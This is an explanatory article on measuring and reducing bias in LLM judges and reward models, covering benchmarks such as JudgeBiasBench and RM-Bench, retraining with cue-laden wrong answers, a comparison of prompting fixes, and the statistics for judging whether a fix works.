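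The average score can hide large changes in individual domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a six-point change in one moves the average by one point, which is within the margin of error. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Xu, Razak and colleagues retrained a 14-billion-parameter judge on people's votes between chatbot answers, and its average went from 67.1% to 67.4%. Five domains improved, but safety fell from 81.1% to 57.3%, mainly because the judge stopped choosing refusals when they were the right answer. They weren't trying to remove a bias, but retraining a judge to remove one could go wrong in the same way.

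*Patterning in Practice* (2026) found opposite changes in accuracy on a different benchmark, RM-Bench, after a real bias fix to a reward model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on pairs where the right answer did. Both changes would be expected if the fix made the model's scores depend less on style. The overall average rose by only 1.7 points, from 66.9% to 68.6%.

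RM-Bench can reveal this because it sorts its pairs by style. RewardBench 2 sorts by skill, so even its separate domain scores don't clearly measure bias. In the safety domain, for example, the good answer is a refusal and the bad ones comply. Refusals tend to be short, so a fix that reduced a judge's preference for long answers might raise its safety score without improving its ability to recognise harmful requests.

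Two judges can also get similar scores on RewardBench 2 and differ greatly in bias. On Li and colleagues' 100 prompts, GPT-6 and the Skywork model they tested were four points apart, but on RM-Bench, elaborate wrong answers misled Skywork far more often than they misled GPT-6.

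## JudgeBiasBench, a test that adds misleading features to answers

JudgeBiasBench varies surface cues on purpose, unlike JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. Zhou and colleagues released it in March 2026 with 4,504 pairs of answers covering 12 biases. The judge sees each pair twice, once in its original form and once with a misleading cue. The main score is the share of the judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added.

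### Earlier tests of bias

One of the first such tests was EvalBiasBench, which Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built by hand in *OffsetBias*. In each of its 80 items, the worse answer has a feature that judges tend to like, such as extra length or precise-sounding detail. The team edited the items until every member agreed on the right verdict. GPT-4o judged 86.9% of them correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 45.0%. The test can detect only large changes because it has just 12 to 17 items for each bias.

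*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests most biases without gold labels. Its test collection, CALM, uses a language model to add a cue to an answer or to the prompt, then measures how often the judge's verdict stays the same. Researchers can run this test on any pairs of answers, but a judge that is wrong both times scores as well as one that is right both times.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared a right answer written in three styles with a wrong answer written in the same three styles, giving nine comparisons per prompt. In the three comparisons where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, a leading Skywork reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

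*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in the first RewardBench. The edits, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, should not change which answer is better. One edit exposed a flaw in RewardBench, where every right maths answer gave its result in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

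### Building the pairs

JudgeBiasBench combines gold labels from people with edits made by a language model. For most of the biases, Zhou and colleagues built the pairs in three steps:

1. Start from human labels. They sampled 500 pairs per bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people marked the better answer. Except when testing length bias, they used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. Park and colleagues had found that length begins to sway a judge beyond that ratio.
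2. Move the cue. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. It had to leave everything else as close to the original as possible.
3. Discard doubtful pairs. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the rewritten answers. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini still preferred the answer that people had preferred.

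The table lists the 12 biases in the benchmark's four groups. The last two columns give the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when the cue was present. Skywork is the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores each answer separately, so the last three tests don't apply to it.

| Group | Bias and cue | Pairs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
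| Superficial quality | Length: more words | 291 | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| | Authority: citations | 380 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| | Beauty: attractive formatting | 304 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| | Assertiveness: a confident tone | 351 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| | Sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering the user | 295 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
| | Sentiment: emotional language | 397 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| | Concreteness: figures and technical terms | 362 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
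| Diversity | Gender: "I am a woman", for example | 327 | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| | Race: "I am black", for example | 297 | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| Context | Bandwagon: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 500 | 19.5 | n/a |
| | Superficial reflection: "wait, wait" between the answers | 500 | 11.9 | n/a |
| Presentation | Position: the worse answer comes first | 500 | 9.6 | n/a |

The last two groups need no rewriting, because the cue is in the prompt or in the order of the answers. In the superficial reflection test, for example, the better answer comes first, and the phrase makes the second look like a correction of it.

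Unlike the other tests, the gender and race tests add a statement of the writer's identity to the start of the better answer, which a biased judge would then mark down. Reward models did badly on these tests, and one lost 55.0% of its correct verdicts on race. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of discriminatory associations. But a judge might dislike any irrelevant opening, and the writer's identity is irrelevant to most questions. The benchmark has no neutral version, such as "I am left-handed", to separate the two explanations.

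Gemini 2.5 Pro's check in step 3 matters because rewriting an answer can change more than the cue. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a training set they built in a similar way. A user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offered a civil debate. While adding attractive formatting to the worse answer, a model turned it into an informative guide to arguing well. The guide was better than the offer of a debate, so they discarded the pair.

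This step reduced the benchmark pairs it covered from 4,500 to 3,004. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs. They found the intended cue in 95 and agreed that the better answer was still better in 97.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself an LLM judge with biases. Its check also removed any pair in which a cue led it to prefer the worse answer. The benchmark may therefore lack the cues that most mislead strong judges, and it may especially understate bias in other Gemini models. The students' check could not reveal this, because they saw only pairs that Gemini had approved. A Gemini model also wrote the cues in the rewritten answers, so a judge could react differently to the same feature in another model's writing.

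### The bias sensitivity rate

The percentages in the table are bias sensitivity rates (BSR):

BSR = correct verdicts that become wrong with the cue / all originally correct verdicts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs correctly. With the cues, 384 of those verdicts became wrong, so its BSR is 384/3,777, or 10.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 of its 3,112 correct verdicts, which is 34.9%. (Zhou and colleagues report 35.2%, because they average the rates for the separate biases.)

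BSR ignores the pairs that a judge got wrong at first, even though some of those verdicts later become right. Claude corrected 291 wrong verdicts, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 corrected just 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. Claude's BSR is a little under a third of GPT-3.5's, but its accuracy fell only about a tenth as much.

Zhou and colleagues give each overall BSR a 95% confidence interval using Wilson's method, which also works for small samples and extreme percentages. With thousands of verdicts it gives almost the same result as the formula used above for JudgeBench, where n is now the number of originally correct verdicts. For Claude the margin is

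1.96 × √(0.102 × 0.898/3,777) = 0.0097

or about 1 point, so the interval runs from about 9.2% to 11.2%. Single biases are much less certain. Claude's 22.1% for formatting rests on roughly 250 correct verdicts, which gives a margin of about 5 points. A developer who saw that figure fall to 19% after a fix could not be confident that the bias had shrunk.

Of the 18 judges tested, Claude had the lowest BSR, and Prometheus-7B, a small model trained for judging, had the highest at 42.4%. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

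### How much of the BSR is bias?

A judge can have a high BSR without being biased. Suppose a judge is unsure about a set of close pairs, and whenever it judges one, it has a 70% chance of being right, whatever cues the answers contain. Of the pairs it gets right the first time, it will get 30% wrong the second time on average, which gives it a BSR of 30%.

This judge's verdicts change equally often in both directions, because the chance of being wrong first and right second is 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 21%. By contrast, a cue that really favours the worse answer should make changes from right to wrong more common than changes from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues compare the two counts with McNemar's test, a paired test of whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

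GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, so the cues clearly misled it. Claude lost 384 and gained 291. That gap is also larger than chance would produce, but it is only 93 verdicts, about 2.5% of those that were originally correct. The Skywork model lost 288 and gained 243. The p-value is 0.056, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the cues had no overall effect. Its BSR of 11.4% is therefore not good evidence that it is biased.

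It isn't evidence that the model is unbiased either. A judge might score answers with added formatting too high and those with added flattery too low, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the totals. Developers should therefore look at the two counts separately for each bias.

A more direct control is to show the judge the unedited pair again and see how often its verdict changes. Ye and colleagues did this for CALM, with the judges set to vary their output somewhat between runs. On pairs drawn from preference data, each judge changed between 7.5% and 14.4% of its verdicts. Claude 3.5 changed 8.5% when the prompt was repeated unchanged and 39.0% when the prompt claimed that a majority favoured one answer, which is convincing evidence of a real bias.

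*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which uses nine of CALM's biases, also reports the repeat rate separately from the effect of the cues. Zhou and colleagues report no repeats, so readers can't tell how much of Claude's 10.2% is ordinary inconsistency. They can't simply subtract CALM's figures from it, because CALM used different pairs and settings.

Repeats would not help with a typical reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time. The right control for such a model is a rewrite that adds no cue. This control could matter a lot, since Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone cut an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of question.

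Even without these controls, JudgeBiasBench can reveal large differences between judges that are about equally accurate on the original pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained for their RewardBench 2 experiments, judged 83.1% of the original pairs correctly, and Skywork judged 83.0% correctly. The first model's BSR was 23.3%, about twice Skywork's 11.4%. Adding the cues made 588 of the first model's correct verdicts wrong and only 161 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell to about 69%, compared with about 81% for Skywork.

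### Retraining judges on misleading answers

Zhou and colleagues also used the benchmark to test their fix, bias-aware training, which expands ordinary training pairs with extra wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote to include misleading cues. For the context and position biases, they reused the benchmark's edits. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still the best, and the 11.9% of new items that failed this check were removed. When a Qwen model repeated the check, it agreed with GPT-4o 83.7% of the time.

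A judge that writes out its verdicts is first trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it earns 1 point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one, and loses half a point if its reply is badly formatted. For one judge, imitation alone lowered BSR only from 26.9% to 26.4%, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 12.7% and the two together lowered it to 10.8%.

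A reward model instead learns to score the better answer above all the worse ones at once, by minimising

loss = −log( e^(b/τ) / (e^(b/τ) + e^(w/τ) + Σ e^(c/τ)) )

Here b is the score of the better answer, w that of the ordinary worse answer, and the sum runs over the extra wrong answers with a cue, each with score c. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores.

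Suppose the better answer scores 2, the ordinary worse one scores 1, and a wrong answer in a confident tone also scores 2. The fraction is then 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. If the confident answer's score drops to 1, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. Training therefore lowers the scores of wrong answers that contain a cue.

The table compares judges trained with and without the extra answers. All figures are percentages, and the last five columns are accuracies.

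| Judge | Training data | BSR | Original pairs | Pairs with cues | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| | Extra answers with cues | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary pairs | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
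| | Extra answers with cues | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary pairs | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| | Extra answers with cues | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 70.1 |

BSR fell by about half for the judge with written verdicts and by about two thirds for the reward models. The reward models trained on ordinary pairs used an older loss function, but this explains little of the difference, because adding the extra answers without changing the loss function still cut the Qwen reward model's BSR from 33.3% to 14.4%.

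The loss in general accuracy looks small. RewardBench scores changed by less than a point. JudgeBench scores fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points. A single drop of that size doesn't mean much on 350 pairs, but all three judges' scores fell. Larger proportions of the new data gave worse results. The best mix for the judge that writes out its verdicts had one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs. With equal numbers of each, its BSR was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and its accuracy on RMB, another benchmark for reward models, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

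The fall in BSR probably overstates how well the fix would work elsewhere, because the training data and the benchmark use the same list of biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search in *BiasScope* to find biases that no such list contained.

The training set that Park and colleagues built in 2024, also called OffsetBias, shows how much the choice of test can matter. Adding it to ordinary training data raised a judge's accuracy on their own EvalBiasBench from 66.3% to 85.0%. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the Qwen reward model's training data, BSR on JudgeBiasBench fell only from 33.3% to 29.6%. With the same loss function, BSR was 14.4% when they used their own data. The two training sets differ in other ways, so the shared list may not explain the whole gap.

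### Ignoring a cue or holding it against the answer

All three retrained judges were more accurate when the cues were present, although a judge that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate with or without them. The Llama reward model's accuracy was 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% on the pairs with cues.

The most likely explanation is that the judges learned a shortcut. Every extra answer in the training data was wrong, so a judge could do well by treating a confident tone or neat formatting as a sign of a wrong answer. The same shortcut works on most of JudgeBiasBench, because the cue nearly always favours the worse answer there too. Park and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own training set, which they say "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction".

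The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have contributed to the gains. It kept only pairs that the model judged correctly with the cue present, which could have made the edited pairs slightly easier than the originals. But the same pairs lowered the accuracy of the judges trained on ordinary data by 8 to 20 points, so easier pairs alone are unlikely to explain the gains.

Testing this requires putting the cue on the better answer as well. RM-Bench has such pairs, but Zhou and colleagues report only its overall average, in which gains on some pairs can cancel out losses on others. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for code, found that accuracy rose sharply when a cue pointed to the right answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one.

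Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* how easily training can teach this shortcut. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions with two options and a claim such as "90% of people choose X". In one version of the training data, the claim always supported the wrong option. The table shows how often the model's choice stayed the same when they added such a claim to new questions.

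| Training data | Claim supports the wrong option | Claim supports the right option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Claim always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Claim right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

The model trained only on false claims became much harder to mislead, but it also began to abandon choices when the claim was true. Training on an equal mix of true and false claims kept most of the improvement and avoided almost all of this side effect, because the claim no longer predicted the answer. The questions were multiple-choice, and nobody has shown that the balanced method works as well for judges of open-ended answers.

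A developer can still use the idea for testing. For the cues that Gemini added by rewriting, the developer would make a second version of each JudgeBiasBench pair with the cue on the better answer. A judge that has learned to ignore the cue should do about equally well on both versions, while one that penalizes answers for containing the cue will be less accurate on the second.

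## Nine bias fixes compared on three test sets

Retraining a judge, as Zhou and colleagues did, takes data, computing power and access to the model's weights. Soumik's 2026 paper compares nine fixes that need fewer resources, all of them ways of prompting or running a judge, on three sets of answer pairs. One fix, judging each pair in both orders, raised all five judges' accuracy on one test set and lowered it on another.

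The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik ran them between April and June 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. But the reversal comes mostly from arithmetic and could happen with any judge.

### The fixes

One of the nine is a plain prompt that asks for a verdict (A, B or tie) with reasons. It serves as the baseline. The main results cover four fixes:

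- Both orders: the judge compares the answers in each order, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.
- Rubric: the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the totals decide the verdict.
- Step-by-step reasoning: the judge must analyse the answers before giving a verdict.
- Combination: one prompt asks for both the rubric scores and the reasoning, and the judge runs it in both orders.

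The other four fixes are a majority vote over three runs of one model, a vote among models from different families, a reference answer, and a larger combination. Voting among copies of one model may not help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the accuracy of a small Qwen judge rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the votes tended to share errors.

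### MT-Bench, LLMBar and the controlled pairs

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. Soumik used 400 of these comparisons, with the human vote as the gold label. The label is a tie in 97 of them (24%).

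These labels depend partly on taste. When ties count as a verdict, pairs of Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed only 63% to 67% of the time, so a judge with 70% accuracy matches the votes about as well as another expert would.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers wanted labels that people would not dispute. They took 100 pairs from existing collections, repairing or dropping any in which the better answer was a matter of taste. They designed the other 319 to mislead a judge.

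The largest group of misleading pairs in LLMBar uses a strong model's answer to a similar instruction as the wrong answer. For example, if a user asked for three names for a bakery, the wrong answer might be a charming slogan for one. The researchers then dropped the candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs. LLMBar's gold labels include no ties, and Soumik used 200 of its pairs.

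The third set has 375 pairs that Soumik built to isolate single biases:

| Pairs | Difference between the answers | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 expansion | One is padded, on average from 64 words to 178, with no new facts | Tie |
| 25 truncation | One stops after about 40% of the text | The complete answer |
| 50 position | None | Tie |
| 100 formatting | One has headings, lists and bold type (50 pairs, each in both orders) | Tie |
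| 150 model family | Different models wrote them | Tie, if they are equally good |

### Biases before any fix

Soumik measures each bias with a signed score:

bias score = share of verdicts for the answer with the cue − share for the answer without it

If a judge picks the formatted answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the plain one in 10 and calls 10 ties, its formatting score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score of zero means no overall preference, and a judge can get it by calling every pair a tie.

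With the plain prompt, formatting was the largest bias for most judges. Averaged over five topics, the scores were 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

The human check on 30 of these pairs suggests that most of the judges' preference for formatting is bias. The two raters chose the formatted version 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so formatting seems to be a matter of taste. Soumik excluded a third rater, who had picked "Response 1" every time. Gemini Flash chose the formatted version in 90% of the pairs and Claude in 83%. Llama's 73% looks closer to the human rate, but it chose the plain version only once, and the rest were presumably ties.

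The preference also depends on the topic. Claude scored 1.00 on maths and 0.00 on creative writing, and GPT-4o scored −0.45 on creative writing, meaning it preferred plain prose there. Lists may make a maths answer easier to follow, so some of the preference on technical questions could be legitimate. Each judge's score on a topic is based on only 20 verdicts.

The judges differed in the direction of their length bias. On the expansion pairs, Llama (+0.44), Gemini Pro (+0.40) and Gemini Flash (+0.24) preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. An earlier version of the paper confused an answer's position with its length when scoring, and so reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. Correcting this changed the sign for Llama and both Gemini models.

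The truncation pairs help explain these scores. A judge that simply prefers long answers should choose the padded answer in an expansion pair and the complete answer in a truncation pair. A judge that recognises completeness should also choose the complete answer, but not the padded one. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of truncation pairs. This is good evidence that Claude and GPT-4o recognise completeness, since they didn't favour padding. It is weak evidence for the other three, because a preference for length would produce the same result.

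Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but the test was weak because it used identical answers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges always called identical answers a tie but often changed their verdicts when two similar answers swapped places. JudgeSense, another 2026 benchmark, reported a conflicting result on position bias.

Soumik's own MT-Bench results also suggest that order mattered. GPT-4o called 14 ties with the plain prompt and 83 when it judged the answers in both orders, so swapping them must have changed many of its verdicts. A few of those changes are probably noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges ten times on identical prompts and found that verdicts flipped at a rate of 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

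### Why judging in both orders helps on one test and hurts on the other

The table shows each judge's accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Test set | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
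| | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Judging in both orders raised Gemini Flash's score from 63.5% to 68.2% on MT-Bench but lowered GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar. The difference comes from how each test treats ties.

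Suppose a judge chooses whichever answer comes first on 20 out of 100 pairs. Its verdicts on the other 80 are the same in both orders, so the fix doesn't affect them.

- On a test like LLMBar, all 20 pairs have a clear winner. With a single order, the judge gets about 10 of them right, because the better answer comes first about half the time. With both orders, all 20 become ties and count as wrong, so accuracy falls by 10 points.
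- On a test like MT-Bench, suppose people called 10 of the 20 pairs ties. With a single order, the judge gets about 5 right, which is half of those with a winner. With both orders, it gets all 10 ties right and the other 10 wrong, so accuracy rises by 5 points.

Let t be the share of the contradictory pairs whose gold label is a tie. Judging in a single order gets about (1 − t)/2 of these pairs right, and judging in both orders gets t right, so the fix raises accuracy when t exceeds one third. Only 24% of the MT-Bench labels are ties, but judges probably contradict themselves more often when two answers are evenly matched, so t could easily exceed one third there. On LLMBar t is zero, so the fix can only lower accuracy.

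By this reasoning, GPT-4o's 11.1-point loss on LLMBar means that it gave contradictory verdicts on about 22% of the pairs. That is plausible, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that swapping the answers changed 32.0% of a small Qwen model's LLMBar verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from several MiniMax models.

The drop on LLMBar probably overstates the damage. The judge got the lost verdicts right only because of the order it happened to see the answers in. If a tie earned half a point, judging in both orders would leave the expected score unchanged. Soumik gives no partial credit for ties, arguing that pipelines built on a judge need a definite verdict. These ties also differ from those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where a new instruction led judges to call a tie despite a moderate difference in quality.

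A developer who needs the judge to pick a winner has other ways to handle position bias. Zheng and colleagues suggested choosing the order at random, which takes one call per pair and lets the bias even out over many comparisons. Zeng and colleagues had the judge reason in both orders and, if its verdicts conflicted, read both explanations and make a final choice. Compared with reasoning in a single order, this raised GPT-4's consistency across orders from 88.3% to 96.2% and its accuracy from 80.2% to 83.0%. However, GPT-4's accuracy was 83.7% when the same prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning.

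### Reasoning and rubrics

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest of the four fixes in Soumik's results. It didn't lower any judge's accuracy on either test set, and it raised Claude's on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%. It also beat the combination for every judge on LLMBar, presumably because the combination includes judging in both orders.

Older judges responded differently. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered its accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%. In its reasoning, GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer.

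On MT-Bench, reasoning cut the number of ties Claude called from 98 to 14, and its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 65.2%. With the plain prompt, it had called almost exactly as many ties as the human voters did, but many must have been on the wrong pairs, so a judge can have a realistic tie rate and still be poor at spotting ties.

The rubric had little effect, except that Llama's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 66.5% to 58.5%. This may be because adding up five scores lets a polished answer make up for ignoring the instruction. The slogan in the bakery example might lose ten points on accuracy and relevance but gain them back on clarity, completeness and depth.

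### Effects on other biases

A fix can also change biases that it wasn't aimed at. These are the length scores on the expansion pairs:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

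Step-by-step reasoning moved four of the five judges towards longer answers and left the fifth unchanged. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough.

The same fix reduced formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The combination, which also asks for reasoning, didn't keep this benefit: Gemini Pro scored 0.74 and Claude 0.73. Judging in both orders changed formatting scores by at most 0.06 and length scores by at most 0.16.

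Many of these changes are too small to trust. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score near zero can be as large as

1.96 × √(1/50) = 0.28

GPT-4o's shift of about 0.3 is the clearest, partly because it appeared with both fixes. The formatting scores come from 100 verdicts on only 50 pairs, each judged in two orders. Treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more certain than they are, and *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for comparing language models, includes a correction for this.

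Claude's results show why accuracy can't replace a measure of bias. The combination raised Claude's MT-Bench accuracy by 11.5 points, the largest gain on that test set, but it didn't reduce Claude's formatting bias, and it turned a slight preference for short answers into a slight preference for long ones.

### Testing whether a gain is luck

The combination raised Gemini Flash's MT-Bench score from 254 correct verdicts out of 400 to 284. McNemar's test can show whether a gain of 30 is more than chance would produce. It uses the fact that both versions of the judge saw the same pairs:

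| | Right with the combination | Wrong with the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the plain prompt | 237 | 17 |
| Wrong with the plain prompt | 47 | 99 |

The 336 pairs on which both versions were right or both were wrong don't help to tell them apart. The test looks only at the other 64, where the fix corrected 47 verdicts and spoiled 17. If the fix made no difference overall, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 64 tosses of a coin. One would expect about 32 corrections, give or take 8. The test turns the imbalance into a single number:

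χ² = (|47 − 17| − 1)² / (47 + 17) = 29²/64 = 13.1

The 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 13.1 has a p-value of 0.0003.

The 7.5-point gain has a margin of error of about 3.9 points with pairing, but the margin would be about 6.5 points with two separate sets of 400 pairs.

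Even the paired result may be slightly less certain than it appears, because the 400 comparisons are not independent. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so there are five comparisons per question on average, and a prompt that helps with one question may help with all the comparisons based on it.

### Correcting for twenty comparisons

Soumik tested four fixes on five judges, which makes 20 comparisons on MT-Bench. If none of the fixes had any effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of looking significant. The chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the comparisons are independent, would be

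1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Holm's method keeps this overall chance at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/20 (0.0025), the second below 0.05/19, the third below 0.05/18, and so on. When a p-value misses its threshold, that result and all the remaining ones count as unproven.

The combination passes for Claude (p below 0.0001) and for Gemini Flash (0.0003). The third-smallest p-value, for step-by-step reasoning with Claude, is 0.004, which is above its threshold of 0.0028. Soumik also ran a regression that analyses all of a judge's verdicts together and allows for some pairs being harder than others. In that regression, the step-by-step result has a p-value of 0.0009 and passes, so either two or three gains are significant, depending on the test.

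Gemini Flash's MT-Bench accuracy rises from 63.5% to 68.2% when it judges in both orders, but the gain isn't significant under either correction method. The evidence that judging in both orders lowers LLMBar accuracy is stronger, since the drops for GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama all remain significant after Holm's correction.

The correction should cover every comparison a researcher ran, including those left out of the main table, and *evalci* applies it this way. If Soumik tested all eight fixes with all five judges, there were 40 comparisons and the first threshold would be 0.00125. The combination's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash would still pass.

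### The smallest detectable effect

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a fix had no effect, because the test may have been too small. The smallest detectable effect is usually defined as the true change that a test would find significant 80% of the time. Soumik puts it at 4 to 5 points for 400 pairs. A rough formula for a paired test is

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √D / n

where n is the number of pairs and D is the number on which exactly one version of the judge is right. If D is 45, the result is 2.8 × 6.7/400 = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

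A fix that changes more verdicts is harder to assess. The combination corrected 42 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 39 correct ones wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. With D at 81, the smallest detectable change was 6.3 points, so the fix could have made GPT-4o a few points better or worse without the test detecting it. A developer who saw only the accuracy before and after the fix might also conclude that the new prompt did almost nothing, when it had changed whether about a fifth of the verdicts were correct.

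Detecting smaller effects requires much larger tests. If a fix changed the correctness of 16% of verdicts, as the combination did for Gemini Flash, a test would need about 3,100 pairs to detect a gain of 2 points. Model leaderboards have the same problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard rested on differences too small for the test to detect reliably.

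Running the judge several times on each pair and averaging the results can also reduce noise. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one sample per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's output usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, repeated calls may therefore be a cheaper way to gain precision than labelling more pairs.

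## Testing a fix on biases it was not built for

Researchers usually test a bias fix on the biases they designed it to remove. This can't show whether the judge now gives more weight to substance or has only learned to detect a few cues. To find out, they have to test the fix on biases they didn't use to build it. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* with a critic model trained on four biases, and compared it with two fixes that need only a prompt.

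### Three new test sets

Yin and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, used seven test sets of 500 items each. Four came from the critic's developers and cover length, position, claims that a majority prefers one answer, and emotional tone. The other three are new:

- Authority: the wrong answer cites invented research, and the right one cites nothing.
- Confidence: the wrong answer sounds certain, and the right one sounds hesitant.
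- Formatting: the wrong solution to a maths problem has headings, typeset equations and a boxed result, and the right one is plain text.

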